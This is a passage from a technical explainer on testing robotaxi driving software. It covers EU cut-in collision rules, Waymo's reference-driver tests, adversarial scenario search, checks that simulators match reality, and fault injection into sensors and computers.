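| 30 km/h | 0.94 s (8 m) | 1.90 s (16 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s (13 m) | 2.47 s (27 m) |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s (20 m) | 3.05 s (42 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27 m) | 3.63 s (61 m) |

The limits in the last column are more lenient because they are based on braking at only 2.4 m/s², since hard braking can throw an unbelted person through the cabin. At 50 km/h, one unbelted passenger more than doubles the gap at which the taxi is not legally required to avoid a collision. For pedestrians and cyclists, however, the limits are based on 6 m/s² even with unbelted people on board.

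A taxi with belted passengers has to avoid the crash in 1,184 of the 1,344 concrete cases in the earlier cut-in scenario. Most of those are easy, and a developer learns more from the cases close to the threshold. The worked example has a gap of 6 metres and a closing speed of 20 km/h. A taxi that brakes as the rule assumes has about 2 metres to spare there, so it could start braking almost 0.4 seconds later and still miss the other car.

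At a gap of 3 metres, the rule allows a collision, but the taxi still has to respond. Its software may switch from avoiding the crash to reducing the harm, for example by braking in a straight line instead of swerving, only if the developer can show that this makes people safer. Braking as the rule assumes would lower the closing speed at impact from 20 to about 12 km/h.

The rule itself has gaps. It measures the TTC when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the taxi's lane, and applies only if that vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticised the draft rule's 30-centimetre limit as arbitrary, because many dangerous everyday situations do not meet it. A taxi that tracks the other car's sideways movement can also recognise the cut-in much earlier. Testers should therefore record when the taxi starts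 to respond, as well as whether it crashes.

The formula also assumes that the other car holds its speed. A separate rule requires the taxi to avoid a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, but makes an exception if another vehicle has cut in. Neither covers a driver who cuts in and then brakes hard. The general duty to avoid foreseeable collisions still applies, but the developer has to work out what that duty requires in this case.

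A taxi travelling at up to 60 km/h must not hit a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the taxi must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

### Comparing the taxi with a model driver

Most conflicts on a city street have no formula for judging the taxi's response. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) proposed two ways of scoring them automatically. A prescriptive rule fails the system after one violation, such as a collision in which everyone else behaved reasonably. A risk-based score rates the severity of each run, and testers then combine many runs of the same functional scenario and compare the result with a tolerable rate of harm. For the 3-metre cut-in, a risk-based score would distinguish a taxi that hits the other car at 12 km/h from one that never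 brakes.

Testers can also put a simulated human driver in the taxi's place and compare the outcomes. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses human driver models to set benchmarks in three types of scenario. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) specifies one model with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and maximum braking of 6 m/s², which takes almost half a second to build up. With these values, the EU formula gives a threshold of 1.45 seconds at a closing speed of 20 km/h, about twice the threshold for the taxi. If the model driver started to react only at the 30-centimetre mark, it would hit the car that cuts in 6 metres ahead. But the model can respond as soon as the other car moves sideways, so an alert human might do better than this calculation suggests.

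The way testers describe the event also matters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared how the UN driver models perform in events from real traffic and in the same events reduced to a few parameters. A real driver may begin to change lanes, hesitate and then go. Describing that movement with a single sideways speed leaves out the hesitation, which removes some of the warning an attentive driver would have had.

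Myers and Saigol had two objections to reference drivers. A regulator would have to build and verify its own driving algorithm to judge everyone else's. And if a taxi had to match the reference driver in every scenario, developers might have to copy how the reference driver drives.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo's 2022 tests show how a developer can use a reference driver at scale. The software has changed since, but the account by Kusano and colleagues is unusually detailed. The tests covered situations where another road user starts a conflict, for example by running a red light, and the taxi has to respond urgently. Waymo left component faults to other methods.

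Waymo built the set of scenarios by combining types of road user, manoeuvre and road layout, then removing combinations that could not occur in the ODD or could not lead to a conflict. It checked the rest against US crash databases, and used recordings of ordinary driving and near-crashes to set realistic speeds and accelerations. When the service expanded from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo found that its cars encountered 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Engineers added a pedestrian who breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider who suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and a person who jumps from the back of a double-parked truck. The set grew to more than 13,000 scenarios, and 48 per cent of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

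Engineers included few scenarios with conflicts that were trivial or impossible for the reference driver. As a check, they ran the reference driver with several reaction times. If its failure rate in a group of scenarios barely changed, they could not use that group to distinguish a good driver from a poor one, so they added more cases.

Waymo called the reference driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", because it is never drunk or tired and never looks away. Its reaction time comes from data on human drivers, who respond faster when a danger develops quickly. Waymo then simulates NIEON braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best of the three outcomes, an advantage no human has. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent when it drove the responding car.

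To pass, the taxi had to do at least as well as the NIEON reference driver in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, across all vehicle conflicts, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo compared the number of collisions and the number of events in which the probability of serious injury exceeded a set limit. The limit was 5 per cent for a collision with another vehicle and 1.5 per cent for a child on foot. NIEON also reacted faster in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which made the standard stricter. The taxi passed on both measures.

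The paper does not report how many of the 13,000 scenarios ended in a crash, for the taxi or for NIEON. It reports that the taxi did no worse than a model whose reaction time Waymo had chosen, which is weaker evidence than a crash count. Comparing groups of scenarios also allows the taxi to crash in a case that NIEON avoids, provided it makes up for this elsewhere in the group. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) raises this concern about human reference models in general. Grouping is a sensible answer to Myers and Saigol's worry about forcing developers to copy the reference. But group totals hide the individual cases that only the taxi failed, which are the most useful results for finding its weak points.

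Waymo's collision count also excluded impacts solely to the taxi's rear and collisions while the taxi was stationary, but its count of serious injury events included them. Neither count included later collisions with other road users caused by the taxi's evasive manoeuvre. If a taxi avoided a pedestrian by braking so hard that a van ran into it, neither count would include the crash, even though being hit from behind is the most common crash for automated cars in the Californian records.

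A Waymo review gives a rare estimate of how much a careful set of scenarios can miss. Waymo examined 419 simulated collisions from road trials in which an operator had taken over and the taxi was responding to someone else's action. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the scenarios had not included. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events.

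Another result shows why someone has to examine the simulations as well as the score. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version had more simulated collisions than its predecessor. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since the taxi still met the standard. That human judgement may well have been right, but the collision count did not support it.

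### Newer reference drivers and an automated critic

According to WireByte's *Waymo Unveils 'Reference Driver' AI to Benchmark Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2026), Waymo has continued to develop its reference driver, working with TU Delft on a model that simulates the split-second decisions of competent human drivers. Waymo hopes the model will contribute to an industry standard, the article reports. Outsiders can check a benchmark much more easily if they can run it. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents one recent model of human collision avoidance whose code and simulation data are public.

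Waymo has also automated some of the scoring. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a driver, a simulator and a critic built around the same foundation model, a large neural network that serves many purposes. The critic checks for undesirable driving in simulation and on the road, which lets Waymo review far more driving than people could watch. But because all three share a foundation model, they could also share its weaknesses. If the model poorly represents people lying on the ground, the simulator may rarely generate one, the driver may fail to recognise one, and the critic may miss the mistake. Checks by people or by independently built software would reduce that risk.

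These publications describe methods more than results. Waymo's announcement of its world model, for instance, includes scenes of tornadoes and floods but no collision rates or measure of how closely the taxi's simulated behaviour matches its behaviour on a track.

### Open autopilots at a junction

Researchers outside the companies can rarely test a robotaxi's software, so Li and colleagues tested four open-source autopilots in 2024: Apollo, Autoware, and those that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. They divided driving into following a road, merging into traffic that has priority, and crossing a junction. For each, they calculated the hardest situation the car could still handle safely.

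Suppose a taxi waiting to merge needs 3 seconds to clear the junction, and a car on the main road is approaching at 50 km/h. The car covers about 42 metres in that time, so the taxi can go first if the car is farther away than that and the taxi has room to stop behind any vehicle ahead. Otherwise, the taxi has to wait. The researchers placed test cases around this boundary, using each autopilot's own acceleration and braking. A safe response existed in every case, so every failure was avoidable.

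All four autopilots had major defects, including accidents, software failures and traffic violations. Most of the accidents happened when an autopilot switched from waiting to going because it overestimated how quickly the car could cross. Other autopilots waited when they had plenty of room, which is safe at the junction but can hold up traffic. Random simulation would rarely find these failures because they depend on a narrow range of distances and speeds.

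*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) added four autopilots that rely on neural networks for the entire driving task. At intersections with yield signs, seven of the eight autopilots switched unsafely from waiting to going in 47.5 to 71.5 per cent of test cases. The eighth, LMDrive, failed there in every configuration. The researchers deliberately chose cases close to the boundary, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a car would crash on the road. The autopilots are also open-source, and no robotaxi company had cleared them to carry passengers in this form.

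More important for how developers test, some autopilots passed a hard case but failed an easier version of it, with more room between the vehicles. Apollo did this in 3.9 per cent of lane-change cases, and the four neural-network autopilots did it in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of cases in at least one type of scenario. In another test, LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres away, but waited when the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, which should have made no difference.

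These results undermine the French severity envelope, in which passing the most extreme cases is supposed to guarantee a safe response to milder ones. If a taxi's software behaves like these autopilots, its developer has to test the milder cases as well.

Li and colleagues identified a similar problem with long manoeuvres. Suppose a taxi starts braking 60 metres from an obstacle and stops in time. If a second test began halfway through that manoeuvre, at the speed the taxi had reached by then, the software might choose a different response. The first test therefore shows only that the taxi can stop from the original starting point.

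The 2025 paper also criticises test methods more broadly, because a method can accept a bad autopilot if its tests are too easy. For example, two cars might approach a merge at equal speed and be able to collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point. If one starts more than 10 metres closer than the other, they will miss each other even if the autopilot does nothing. The autopilot then passes only because of lucky timing, so Li and colleagues count a test as relevant only if the autopilot has to change its speed.

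A test method can also reject a good autopilot by giving it an impossible task. One proposed solution is to make simulated road users obey traffic rules. That goes too far for a robotaxi, which will meet drivers who run red lights and must avoid foreseeable collisions under EU law. It makes more sense to keep the lawbreakers and check that each scenario leaves the taxi a safe way out. Waymo similarly excludes from its sample most conflicts that its reference driver cannot handle.

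### Searching for failures

A fixed set of scenarios can reveal only the weaknesses that its cases happen to trigger. Adaptive search chooses new tests based on earlier results. To test cut-ins, for example, a search program might run 100 random combinations of speed, gap and sideways movement, and record how close the taxi came to a crash in each. It would then mix values from the closest calls, run the new combinations, and repeat. When the other car's entire path can vary, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to drive the other car in ways that make the taxi fail. Testers call the resulting scenarios adversarial.

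This can quickly lead to failures that nobody had imagined. But the search selects any scenario that produces a crash, even one the taxi could not have avoided. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 accidents generated by one such tool, AV-Fuzzer. The simulated road users had caused 151 of them. The search can also produce near-duplicates. A tool called DoppelTest produced 52 scenarios that ended in accidents, but 48 of them came from four underlying situations, with differences that should not have affected the autopilot. A developer who counted crashes would greatly overestimate the number of separate weak points. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* addresses the problem of unavoidable crashes by including responsibility for a crash in the search.

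The failure rate in a search does not estimate the crash rate on the road. If 300 of 1,000 searched cut-ins end in a collision, the 30 per cent figure mainly reflects how well the program searched for dangerous cut-ins. To estimate frequency, testers have to weight each result by its exposure, as Op den Camp and de Gelder do, so that a rare cut-in does not count for more because the search ran it many times.

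This correction needs good traffic data. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) used 414,770 recorded cut-ins to calculate how often each combination of gap and closing speed occurs. It then chose its tests based on that frequency and on how difficult each combination is for a simulated driver. Even a dataset this large contains few of the most extreme cut-ins, where crashes are most likely.

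Waymo preferred a fixed set of scenarios for its collision avoidance tests because engineers can compare two software versions only if both face the same ones. It used other methods to look for unknown failures. This split seems sound, provided engineers add the failures they find to the fixed set. Over many releases, they may also tune the software to the set, which would make a good score weaker evidence of how the taxi will handle new situations.

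### Checking the simulator itself

In the 6-metre cut-in, the taxi can avoid the crash if it starts braking within about half a second. If the simulated cameras recognise the other car 0.4 seconds faster than the real ones do, a taxi that would crash on the road can pass the test in simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call this false confidence. The opposite error is a false alarm, where engineers spend time fixing a failure that exists only in the simulator.

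Delays inside the computer can have the same effect. Waymo's simulator does not run in real time, so without a correction the driving software could finish its calculations before the next simulated sensor data arrived. Engineers therefore gave each software module a delay longer than 95 per cent of those measured on the road. They also repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software. In 95 per cent of comparisons, the collision score for a group of scenarios changed by no more than 1.5 per cent of the scenarios in that group. This shows that the simulator's results were consistent, but they could still be inaccurate.

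To check its simulator against reality, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a closed track with the same software before each launch of a driverless service. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as occurred on the track. In most runs, the simulated taxi also had to be level with or ahead of the real one at any given moment, showing that it had not braked too early.

These requirements are sensible but leave two gaps. First, the first condition compares totals, so five simulated crashes could match five on the track even if they happened in different scenarios. Second, because the taxi might hit something on the track, Waymo could use only soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. The track comparison therefore did not directly check the 52 per cent of scenarios that involved a conflict with another vehicle.

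Sensor models are a common source of error, and realistic images do not guarantee a realistic test. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) studies simulated rain. For a perception test, simulated rain should worsen the taxi's object recognition in the same way as real rain, and only real measurements can show whether it does. The same applies to Waymo's fog test, in which engineers modified the sensor data to imitate light fog and reran the entire set of scenarios.

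World models make the problem harder. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with the better-looking video was worse at following the car's commands. A likely reason is that the training data mostly show people driving normally. The data contain few emergency swerves, so the models have little basis for predicting what happens after one, which a collision test depends on. World models can continue a scene where reconstruction breaks down, but their main weakness as evidence is that no recording exists to check the new part against.

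Oefinger and colleagues would accept such a simulator's results as safety evidence only if it meets several requirements. Its developer has to show that the simulated world responds to the taxi's actions, state the conditions and length of time for which the simulator is reliable, and make it reject tests outside those limits. The developer also needs a way to tell the simulator's errors from the taxi's, and good results in simulation have to correspond to good results in reality. For Vista and Epona, the researchers measured only how well the simulated world responds to the car's actions and how long it stays reliable. They did not include Waymo's model in the comparison.

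Simulated people can be just as misleading. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a published driver model on 3,279 real motorway lane changes, one at a time, and then put it back into the same situations. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7 per cent of them and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. It was meant to help automated cars predict other drivers, and newer models may do much better, but the test is a good one for any simulated road user. If a simulated driver cannot repeat a lane change that a real person completed safely, its behaviour around a taxi that has just braked hard is not credible.

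Published research helps only partly with these checks. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality, and 94 per cent of them reported some kind of measurement or validation. But only 61 studies measured more than one of four things: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's movement, and safety outcomes such as collisions. A study may show that simulated images resemble real ones without showing that the taxi would crash in the same situations in simulation as in reality.

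A developer therefore has to state which results its simulator can support. A 10 June 2026 proposal for the new UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For a cut-in test, the documentation should include the measured error in recognition time, since a few tenths of a second can change the result.

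## Fault injection: what happens when sensors, computers or brakes fail

Most collision simulations model a taxi that works properly. To find out what happens when something fails, engineers inject faults, for example by disconnecting a sensor or delaying its data.

### From the fault to the response

If a lidar connector works loose, the automated driving system has to detect the fault, assess its severity, and then either drive on or begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. The developer may also design an intermediate response, such as driving more slowly and not changing lanes. The European Commission requires the developer to tell the authority which faults trigger this reduced mode and what the taxi can still do in it.

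Each step can go wrong separately. The ADS may miss the fault, detect it but underestimate it, or judge it correctly and then stop badly. These errors can end in the same crash but need different repairs, so testers should record the time of each step as well as the outcome. Research often covers only part of the sequence. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that researchers evaluated some recent failure detectors only on fixed datasets, which cannot show whether a car could have acted on the warning.

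Detection time matters because the taxi keeps moving while a fault goes undetected. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres per second, so a half-second delay adds about 7 metres to its stopping distance. If a taxi braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped just short of a parked van, the same taxi braking half a second later would hit the van at about 33 km/h, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

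An ADS can't treat every irregularity as a failure, though, because one missing lidar scan may be a harmless glitch. If the lidar scans ten times a second and the ADS waits for three missing scans before it responds, the response is delayed by 0.3 seconds, during which the taxi travels 4 metres. A shorter wait would produce more false alarms, each of which could stop a working taxi in traffic. A developer can measure the delay by injecting faults, and can count false alarms by driving the taxi with no faults injected.

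### Obvious faults and silent ones

Faults differ greatly in how easily the ADS can detect them:

| Fault | Example | Is it easy to detect? |
|---|---|---|
| Total sensor loss | A connector works loose and the lidar stops sending data. | Yes, because the data stops. |
| Partial blockage | Mud or a plastic bag covers part of a camera lens. | Often not. Images keep arriving, with part of the street missing. |
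| Frozen or delayed data | A camera repeats the same image, or its images arrive a second late. | Only if the ADS checks timestamps and compares successive images. |
| Miscalibration | A bump in the road turns the lidar slightly. | No. The data looks normal, but objects appear in the wrong place. |
| False objects | Radar waves bounce off a wall and produce a ghost vehicle. | Only if another sensor contradicts the radar. |
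| Wrong position | A satellite positioning error puts the taxi in the next lane. | Only by comparison with a map or other sensors. |
| Computer crash | The operating system hangs. | Yes, if a second computer expects a regular signal from the first. |
| Power loss | A blown fuse switches off several sensors. | Yes, if the monitoring computer has its own power supply. |
| Brake or steering fault | A leak weakens one of the brake circuits. | Sometimes. The loss may show only when the taxi brakes hard. |
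| Lost connection to remote assistance | The taxi drives into an area without a mobile signal. | Yes, although a slow connection is harder to recognise than a dead one. |

Silent faults, which the automated driving system does not detect, are generally more dangerous for a robotaxi than detected ones, because the system keeps using bad data and nothing triggers a minimal risk maneuver.

How long a fault lasts also affects detection. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes permanent faults, which remain until someone repairs the part, from transient ones, such as a single bit flipped by electromagnetic interference. Intermittent faults come and go. A lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures may work in the workshop, so a test that only unplugs the lidar would miss the version of the fault that is hardest to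 detect.

The same symptom can have very different causes. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort camera, lidar and radar faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Fog and glare fall under ISO 21448, while hardware, calibration and software faults fall under ISO 26262, but a tester can imitate all of them by altering the sensor data.

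The researchers released 94 programs that do this at four levels of severity and label every altered frame with its fault. Developers can use the labels to check whether a diagnostic program identifies the right fault. According to Possenti and colleagues, most such programs learn from datasets with a lot of bad weather and few hardware or software faults. They may therefore be much better at recognising rain than at recognising a frozen camera. Research on radar faults is also comparatively scarce.

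### Software, test rigs and complete cars

The cheapest way to inject a fault is in software. A small program sits between two parts of the ADS and changes the data passing between them, for example by blanking half an image or rotating the lidar points. It can also leave the sensor data alone and delete a pedestrian from the list of objects the ADS has recognised. This works with any combination of sensors and quickly shows whether the planning software can handle the error, but it doesn't show how much mud on a sensor would make the ADS miss a pedestrian.

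In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs on the computers that the car would use, while a simulator provides a virtual street. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes a rig where a small embedded computer processes up to six camera streams ten times a second and issues driving commands a hundred times a second. The rig can reveal problems that ordinary simulation misses, such as a calculation that finishes late because the processor is busy. Engineers can also flip individual bits in the processor and trace how the error spreads.

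The rig's hardware costs less than $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car. But the rig has no brakes or steering, so it can't reveal a sticking valve. Engineers can also stress hardware physically. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) mentions exposing it to different temperatures and voltages.

Only a complete car has the real sensors, wiring, brakes and tyres all affecting each other. EU rules require the approval authority to check how the automated driving system (ADS) reacts to a fault in "any individual unit". Testers simulate the fault by sending the signals the unit would produce if it had failed internally, or by acting on its mechanical parts. Tests on a complete car are slow and can be dangerous, so a developer can run far fewer of them than on a rig.

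Software that injects faults into a moving car must also work quickly. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) had to alter each camera image within 33 milliseconds and each lidar scan within 200. Two detailed snow simulations took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per scan, so the researchers wrote simpler versions of the weather effects. The simple fog and rain made the lidar system lose more objects than the detailed versions did, while the simple snow made it lose far fewer than the two detailed snow simulations did. Terms like "heavy fog" therefore mean little in a test report unless the developer has compared the simulated fog with real fog.

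### Finding the few faults that matter

Random fault injection can waste almost all of its runs. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) injected 5,000 random faults into two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, over several weeks without causing a single dangerous situation. About 2 per cent of the single-bit flips sent a wrong value to the car's controls, but the systems always recovered. Such systems recalculate their commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief error has little time to affect the car, and filters smooth out sudden jumps. In many scenes there was also nothing nearby to hit.

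The researchers ran these random tests with their own tool, DriveFI, as a baseline. The tool's main purpose is to choose faults by calculating their effect on the car's safety margin:

safety margin = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop

DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a model of how a change in one part of a system affects the likely states of the other parts. For each possible fault, the network estimates the car's speed and position a moment later. DriveFI then recalculates the margin and keeps only the faults that would reduce a positive margin to zero or less.

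The 98,400 candidate faults each set a value in the software to its minimum or maximum. Simulating all of them would have taken 615 days. DriveFI picked out 561 in less than four hours, and 460 of these proved dangerous. All 460 occurred in 68 of 7,200 scenes, each a single camera frame.

One example shows why so few moments matter. A car was accelerating on a motorway at about 120 km/h when another car began to change lanes in front of it, reducing the safety margin from 20 metres to 2. At that moment, DriveFI raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car sped up, and even its hardest braking could no longer prevent a crash. A few seconds earlier, the same fault would have used up only part of a comfortable margin.

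The comparison with random injection somewhat overstates the targeted method's advantage, since some of the random tests flipped only a single bit, a much smaller disturbance than forcing a value to its maximum. In 7.35 per cent of the random tests, the software hung or the operating system crashed, a result that deserves more attention than it got. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle these cases, but that assumption needs to be tested for cars without a driver.

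### Camera and lidar faults in a complete driving system

DriveFI mainly corrupted values inside the computer. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) altered the sensor data instead. The study tested Baidu's Apollo, which uses sensor fusion to combine camera and lidar data. Its 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults ranged from a cracked lens to interference from another car's lidar.

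The researchers ran each fault in 100 traffic scenarios and repeated the whole experiment ten times. They also ran every scenario without the fault, and counted a violation only if the healthy system had driven safely. A search program varied details such as the angle of a tilted lidar to find the most harmful versions. These are some of the averages:

| Fault | Scenarios with a safety violation, out of 100 |
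|---|---|
| Lidar tilted | 95 |
| Lidar moved from its mounting position | 91 |
| Rain, snow or mud on the lidar | 86 |
| Lidar beams lost through ageing | 61 |
| Broken camera lens | 34 |
| Overexposed camera | 28 |
| Camera lens partly covered | 26 |
| Camera tilted | fewer than 1 |
| Mist on the camera lens | fewer than 1 |

Apollo depends on the lidar to judge distances. When the lidar tilts, objects appear in the wrong place, and a camera's flat image can't fully correct the error. A tilted camera is less of a problem because the lidar still supplies good distances. A tilted lidar is also a silent fault, since it keeps sending complete and plausible scans. Developers whose systems work like Apollo should therefore make checking the lidar's alignment a priority.

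Some camera faults unexpectedly made Apollo misread traffic lights. When a colour error gave the image a reddish tint, Apollo read green lights as red and stopped at the junction. With a yellowish tint, it read yellow lights as green and drove through.

The program searched for harmful angles, so the figures do not mean that 95 per cent of tilted lidars would lead to a violation on the road. Violations include not only crashes but also blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. A taxi that detects a failed lidar and stops safely at the kerb therefore commits a violation, because it has not reached its destination.

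Some fault-injection studies use scores that penalize a car for stopping safely. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) corrupts the camera, the lidar or both for an entire simulated route. It then multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty for infractions, so a car that stops safely halfway loses half its score. These measures suit research on how well a system keeps driving with poor data, but a robotaxi developer also needs a measure that counts a prompt and well-chosen stop as a success.

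Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the failures with a real car running Apollo 6.0. They covered the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at the sensors. Cardboard boxes stood in for other road users. On average, they reproduced 60 per cent of the failures with a covered lens, about 80 per cent of those with a tilted or displaced lidar, and 92 per cent of those with strong light.

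That is good evidence that the simulated faults were realistic. But the researchers selected cases that had failed in simulation, so the experiment can't show how many faults looked harmless in the simulator but would be dangerous in a real car.

### Why detection scores can mislead

An easier test would be to alter recorded sensor data and count how many objects the ADS still detects. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco checked whether such a score predicts how a car drives. They applied 72 kinds of interference to recorded data, then tried those that ran fast enough for live driving on a Volkswagen Passat on a public street with parked cars. The car drove at 20 km/h in 119 runs, steered by either a camera-based neural network or a lidar-based system.

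For the lidar system, the detection score was a poor predictor of how well the car drove. One form of random noise left 96 per cent of the detections intact, yet the car failed at all three severity levels and hit an obstacle at two of them. Thinning out the lidar points reduced detections to 74 per cent on average, but the car completed the route even at the highest severity.

The timing of missed detections is a likely explanation. The system briefly stopped detecting parked cars and then picked them up again, although it detected nearby vehicles in at least 94 per cent of cases during successful runs. An average over the whole route does not distinguish between a missed detection on an open stretch, which may matter little, and one just before a parked car, which can cause a collision.

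The camera results were similarly mixed. Adding artificial objects to the image changed the predicted steering only slightly on average, but made the car oversteer at three of the four severity levels tested. Simulated raindrops on the lens changed the predictions more on average, but the car still finished the route.

Both driving systems were simple, and neither could fall back on a second type of sensor, so a robotaxi might perform much better. The 119 runs covered dozens of kinds of interference, which left very few runs for each combination. But the mismatch between detection scores and driving is large enough that a developer should not use the scores to decide which faults are safe to leave out of driving tests.

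### The same fault in different traffic

Suppose every image reaches the ADS one second late. On an empty, straight road, the taxi may drive almost normally. But suppose it is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic while a car approaches at 50 km/h. If the delayed data puts that car 50 metres away, it is actually 36 metres away and will arrive in 2.6 seconds. A taxi that needs 3 seconds to clear the junction would pull out in front of it.

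Yuan and Kurdahi measured this dependence on their rig. Their system lost a fixed share of its camera frames while it followed another vehicle, drove through a sharp bend or overtook. The table shows how often it completed the task:

| Lost frames | Following | Sharp bend | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

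The system tolerated losing one frame in ten when following another car, but the same loss made it fail almost half the time when overtaking, probably because it has to track several changing distances at once. A test limited to following would miss this weakness. Computing faults that flipped bits did the least harm in the software that recognises objects and the most in the software that controls the car, where little can correct the error before it reaches the wheels.

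Nascimento and colleagues studied a simulated car that had to find a gap in crossing traffic at a junction without traffic lights. They altered the information passing from perception to control in 9,661 runs and compared these with 8,695 runs that contained only ordinary sensor error. The alterations roughly tripled the odds of a collision, from about 1 in 100.

Missing vehicles were the most dangerous, at 5.2 times the baseline odds, followed by a blind area at 4.9 times. Errors in the direction of other vehicles raised the odds 2.5 times, phantom vehicles 2.2 times and delays 1.8 times. Phantom vehicles may cause crashes because the car adjusts its speed to avoid them and ends up in the path of a real vehicle.

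This ranking applies to one junction and a deliberately simple controller. On a motorway, a phantom vehicle might be worse than a blind area to the side, since it could make the taxi brake hard in front of a lorry. Nascimento and colleagues also found that shifting the apparent position of other vehicles significantly reduced the distance to them without significantly increasing collisions, so testers who counted only crashes would have missed the loss of safety margin.

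The timing of a fault matters even in much simpler systems. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a simulated vehicle in which a delayed sensor signal caused no problem during the first two minutes. Later in the drive, the same fault pushed the engine speed outside its safe limits.

Testers therefore have to combine faults with traffic, which quickly increases the number of tests. Combining 20 types of fault with the 1,344 cases of the earlier cut-in scenario gives 26,880 tests. Yuan and Kurdahi assume 12 minutes per run for setup and driving, so a single rig would take 224 days to run them all. That covers one traffic scenario, with one severity and one starting time for each fault.

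Yuan and Kurdahi use a language model to write the combined tests, which cuts the estimated preparation time from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault but doesn't shorten the test runs. The generated tests were also somewhat too easy in the hardest case. With 10 per cent of the frames missing, the system completed 62 per cent of the generated overtaking tests, compared with 55 per cent of those engineers built by hand. Choosing tests by safety margin, as DriveFI does, saves far more time, but it can miss dangerous combinations if the model used to choose the tests is wrong.

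### When the backup fails too

Since no human can take over, a robotaxi needs a way to keep operating after a fault, at least until it has stopped. The European Commission's examples include a separate backup system, different systems that perform the same function, and a reduced mode that uses only part of the automated driving system. If the developer relies on a backup, it has to explain to the authority how the car switches to the backup and how the car checks that it works.

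Engineers should test the switch to the backup computer by crashing the main one during turns and emergency braking, as well as in steady driving. A backup that needs half a second to take over may be adequate on a straight road, but in the middle of a left turn at 20 km/h, the taxi would travel almost 3 metres with nothing steering it.

A backup can also fail long before anyone needs it. Suppose a backup computer fails on average once in 10,000 hours of operation, and the taxi runs for 10 hours a day. If the taxi checks the backup every morning, the chance that the backup has failed at any given moment is about 1 in 2,000. If the only check is a mechanic's monthly inspection, the chance rises to about 1 in 67. In a fault-injection test, engineers can disable the backup first and see whether the taxi still starts a trip.

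Sensor fusion can create a similar problem because, as Possenti and colleagues explain, it can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which sensor is faulty. The taxi then drives well on its remaining sensors, and a tester might record a success. But if the system hasn't detected the fault, the taxi may continue for weeks with one sensor fewer than assumed in its safety case. A good result requires the ADS to drive safely and report the fault.

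The most serious threat to redundancy is a common-cause failure, where a single event disables both the main system and its backup. One blown fuse can cut the power to two computers. Two copies of the same program can crash on the same input, and one pothole can knock a camera and a lidar out of alignment. Adding more copies doesn't help if they all share the same weakness.

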